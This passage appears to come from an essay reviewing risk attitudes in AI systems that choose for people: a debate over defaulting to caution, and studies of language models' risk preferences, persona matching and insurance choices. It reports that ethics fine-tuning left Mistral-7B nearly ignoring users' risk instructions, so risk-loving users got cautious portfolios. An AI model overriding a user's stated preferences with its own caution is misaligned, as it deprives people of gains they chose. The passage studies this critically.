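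Sharing works only if the gambles are independent. If all 1,000 depend on whether the same market rises, there is a 20% chance that everyone gets nothing and has no winnings to share. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems often act in correlated ways, and cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. Copies of one AI can also share an error. If they all put the chance of winning at 80% when it is really 70%, the average payoff falls to $2,800, and repeating the gamble many times will almost certainly pay less than taking the sure $3,000 each time. Developers who want to rely on large numbers of gambles therefore need good evidence that the probabilities are right and that the gambles won't all fail together.

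### Users whose attitudes are unknown

An AI will often have to choose for someone before it has learned much about them. Buchak's proposed rule, quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, is to assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless you know otherwise. For a group, this means following the most cautious member whose attitude to risk is reasonable.

Buchak appeals to a common moral intuition. A carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway. The driver doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if every passenger turns out to have preferred the risk. Thoma finds this rule of defaulting to caution attractive for an AI that chooses for people whose attitudes to risk its designers don't know.

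Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious may retire with much less money, which is also a loss of something they value. Treating that loss as less serious is already a form of risk aversion. On their account, developers who adopt the rule are using their own attitude to risk to decide which attitude to build in.

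The AI's choice also depends heavily on which attitudes to risk count as "within reason". Suppose an AI has to choose between $2,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 for a stranger who values every dollar equally. If the most cautious reasonable risk function is p², the gamble is worth $2,560 and the AI takes it. If p⁴ is also reasonable, the gamble is worth only about $1,640 and the AI takes the $2,000. A risk-neutral stranger would then get $1,200 less than the gamble pays on average.

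The rule seems more reasonable in the carpool example than in this one, because the carpool's safe option delays the passengers by a few minutes and the risky one could kill them. The rule is a good default when a mistake would be severe or permanent and being cautious means giving up little. If caution would require a large sacrifice, the AI should ask the person. The rule no longer applies once the person's attitude to risk is known, so developers who can easily learn their users' attitudes have no good reason to keep relying on it.

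### The attitudes of language models

Many AI agents now run on language models, which can favour safe or risky options even if nobody chose that preference. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five standard tests of risk attitudes, 100 times each. One test asked how much of $10 to put into an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Some models regularly invested everything and others nothing. Models that took more risks than others with small sums mostly still did so when the sums were 10 or 100 times larger.

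The researchers then trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, a small version of the training that developers use to make chatbots behave well. Mistral-7B, which had started with the fewest safeguards, changed the most.

| Test | Mistral before training | Mistral after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars invested out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
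| Choice among six gambles (1 = safest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Share in stocks rather than bonds (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in scores on ethical questions reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8% across the five models. GPT-4o barely changed, but it already answered more than 90% of those questions correctly, so training had little room to improve it.

When a model chooses for someone, it matters more whether it can still adopt that person's attitude to risk when told to. In the choice between stocks and bonds, instructions to be risk-loving or risk-averse moved the original Mistral model's answer between 7.23 and 3.56. After the full training, the same instructions moved it only between 3.92 and 3.61, so a risk-loving user would have got nearly the same portfolio as a risk-averse one.

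The training doesn't always have this effect. A version trained only on harmless answers invested $9.00 of its $10 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse, a wider range than the original model's. The fully trained version invested nothing under any instruction, but this may reflect damage to a small model rather than stable risk aversion. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%. Training the same model on unrelated text would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Developers still have reason to repeat the tests after every round of training, because an update meant to improve an assistant's manners could also change how it invests.

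Matching a described person's attitude to risk is harder for a model than following a one-word instruction. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 invented personas, each a short biography with an age, a job and some interests. When asked directly, Llama3-8B classed 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When it had to invest $10 on a persona's behalf, it put an average of $6.33 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women.

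The differences vanished when the models had a more complex task, which was to compare gambles, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, with a list of sure amounts. Liu and colleagues fitted the functions of prospect theory to the answers. The exponent for gains was 1.22 for both men and women, and it hardly varied with age. A model may describe a persona as cautious and then choose for that persona much as it would for anyone else.

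Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by training the models to prefer statements that suited each persona's attitude. The estimates moved in the right direction, but not far. For personas described as cautious about both gains and losses, the weight Llama gave to losses relative to gains rose from 0.32 to 0.55. A weight below 1 means that losses count for less than equal gains, so the trained model was still far from cautious about losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weight at 2.25 for people.

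The training labels are also a problem, because they came from the models' own initial judgments, which classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse. Surveys find that women are somewhat more cautious on average, but a proxy trained this way would treat almost every woman as cautious before she had made a choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest population averages only as a starting point and warn that using them can mean failing to treat people as individuals.

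Newer models do better when they are told the person's attitude to risk explicitly and the options are concrete. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of system that looks up similar past cases. Each chose among four health insurance options for three imaginary people, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The older system learned from 5,000 examples. The language models saw no examples, but answered each question five times as the target person and five times as the other two, and the method weighed these answers against each other. On 1,000 test questions per person, the two approaches matched their targets about equally well, though the older system was slightly better for the person with a risk tolerance of 0.5.

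The correct answers in this test came from a dataset that labelled each option with a level of risk tolerance, and the researchers used a neural network to fill in the levels between its four original labels. The results therefore show that these systems can follow a risk level that someone supplies. Real insurance buyers have no such label, and a buyer who calls themselves moderate might still reject the plan that the dataset treats as correct for a tolerance of 0.5.
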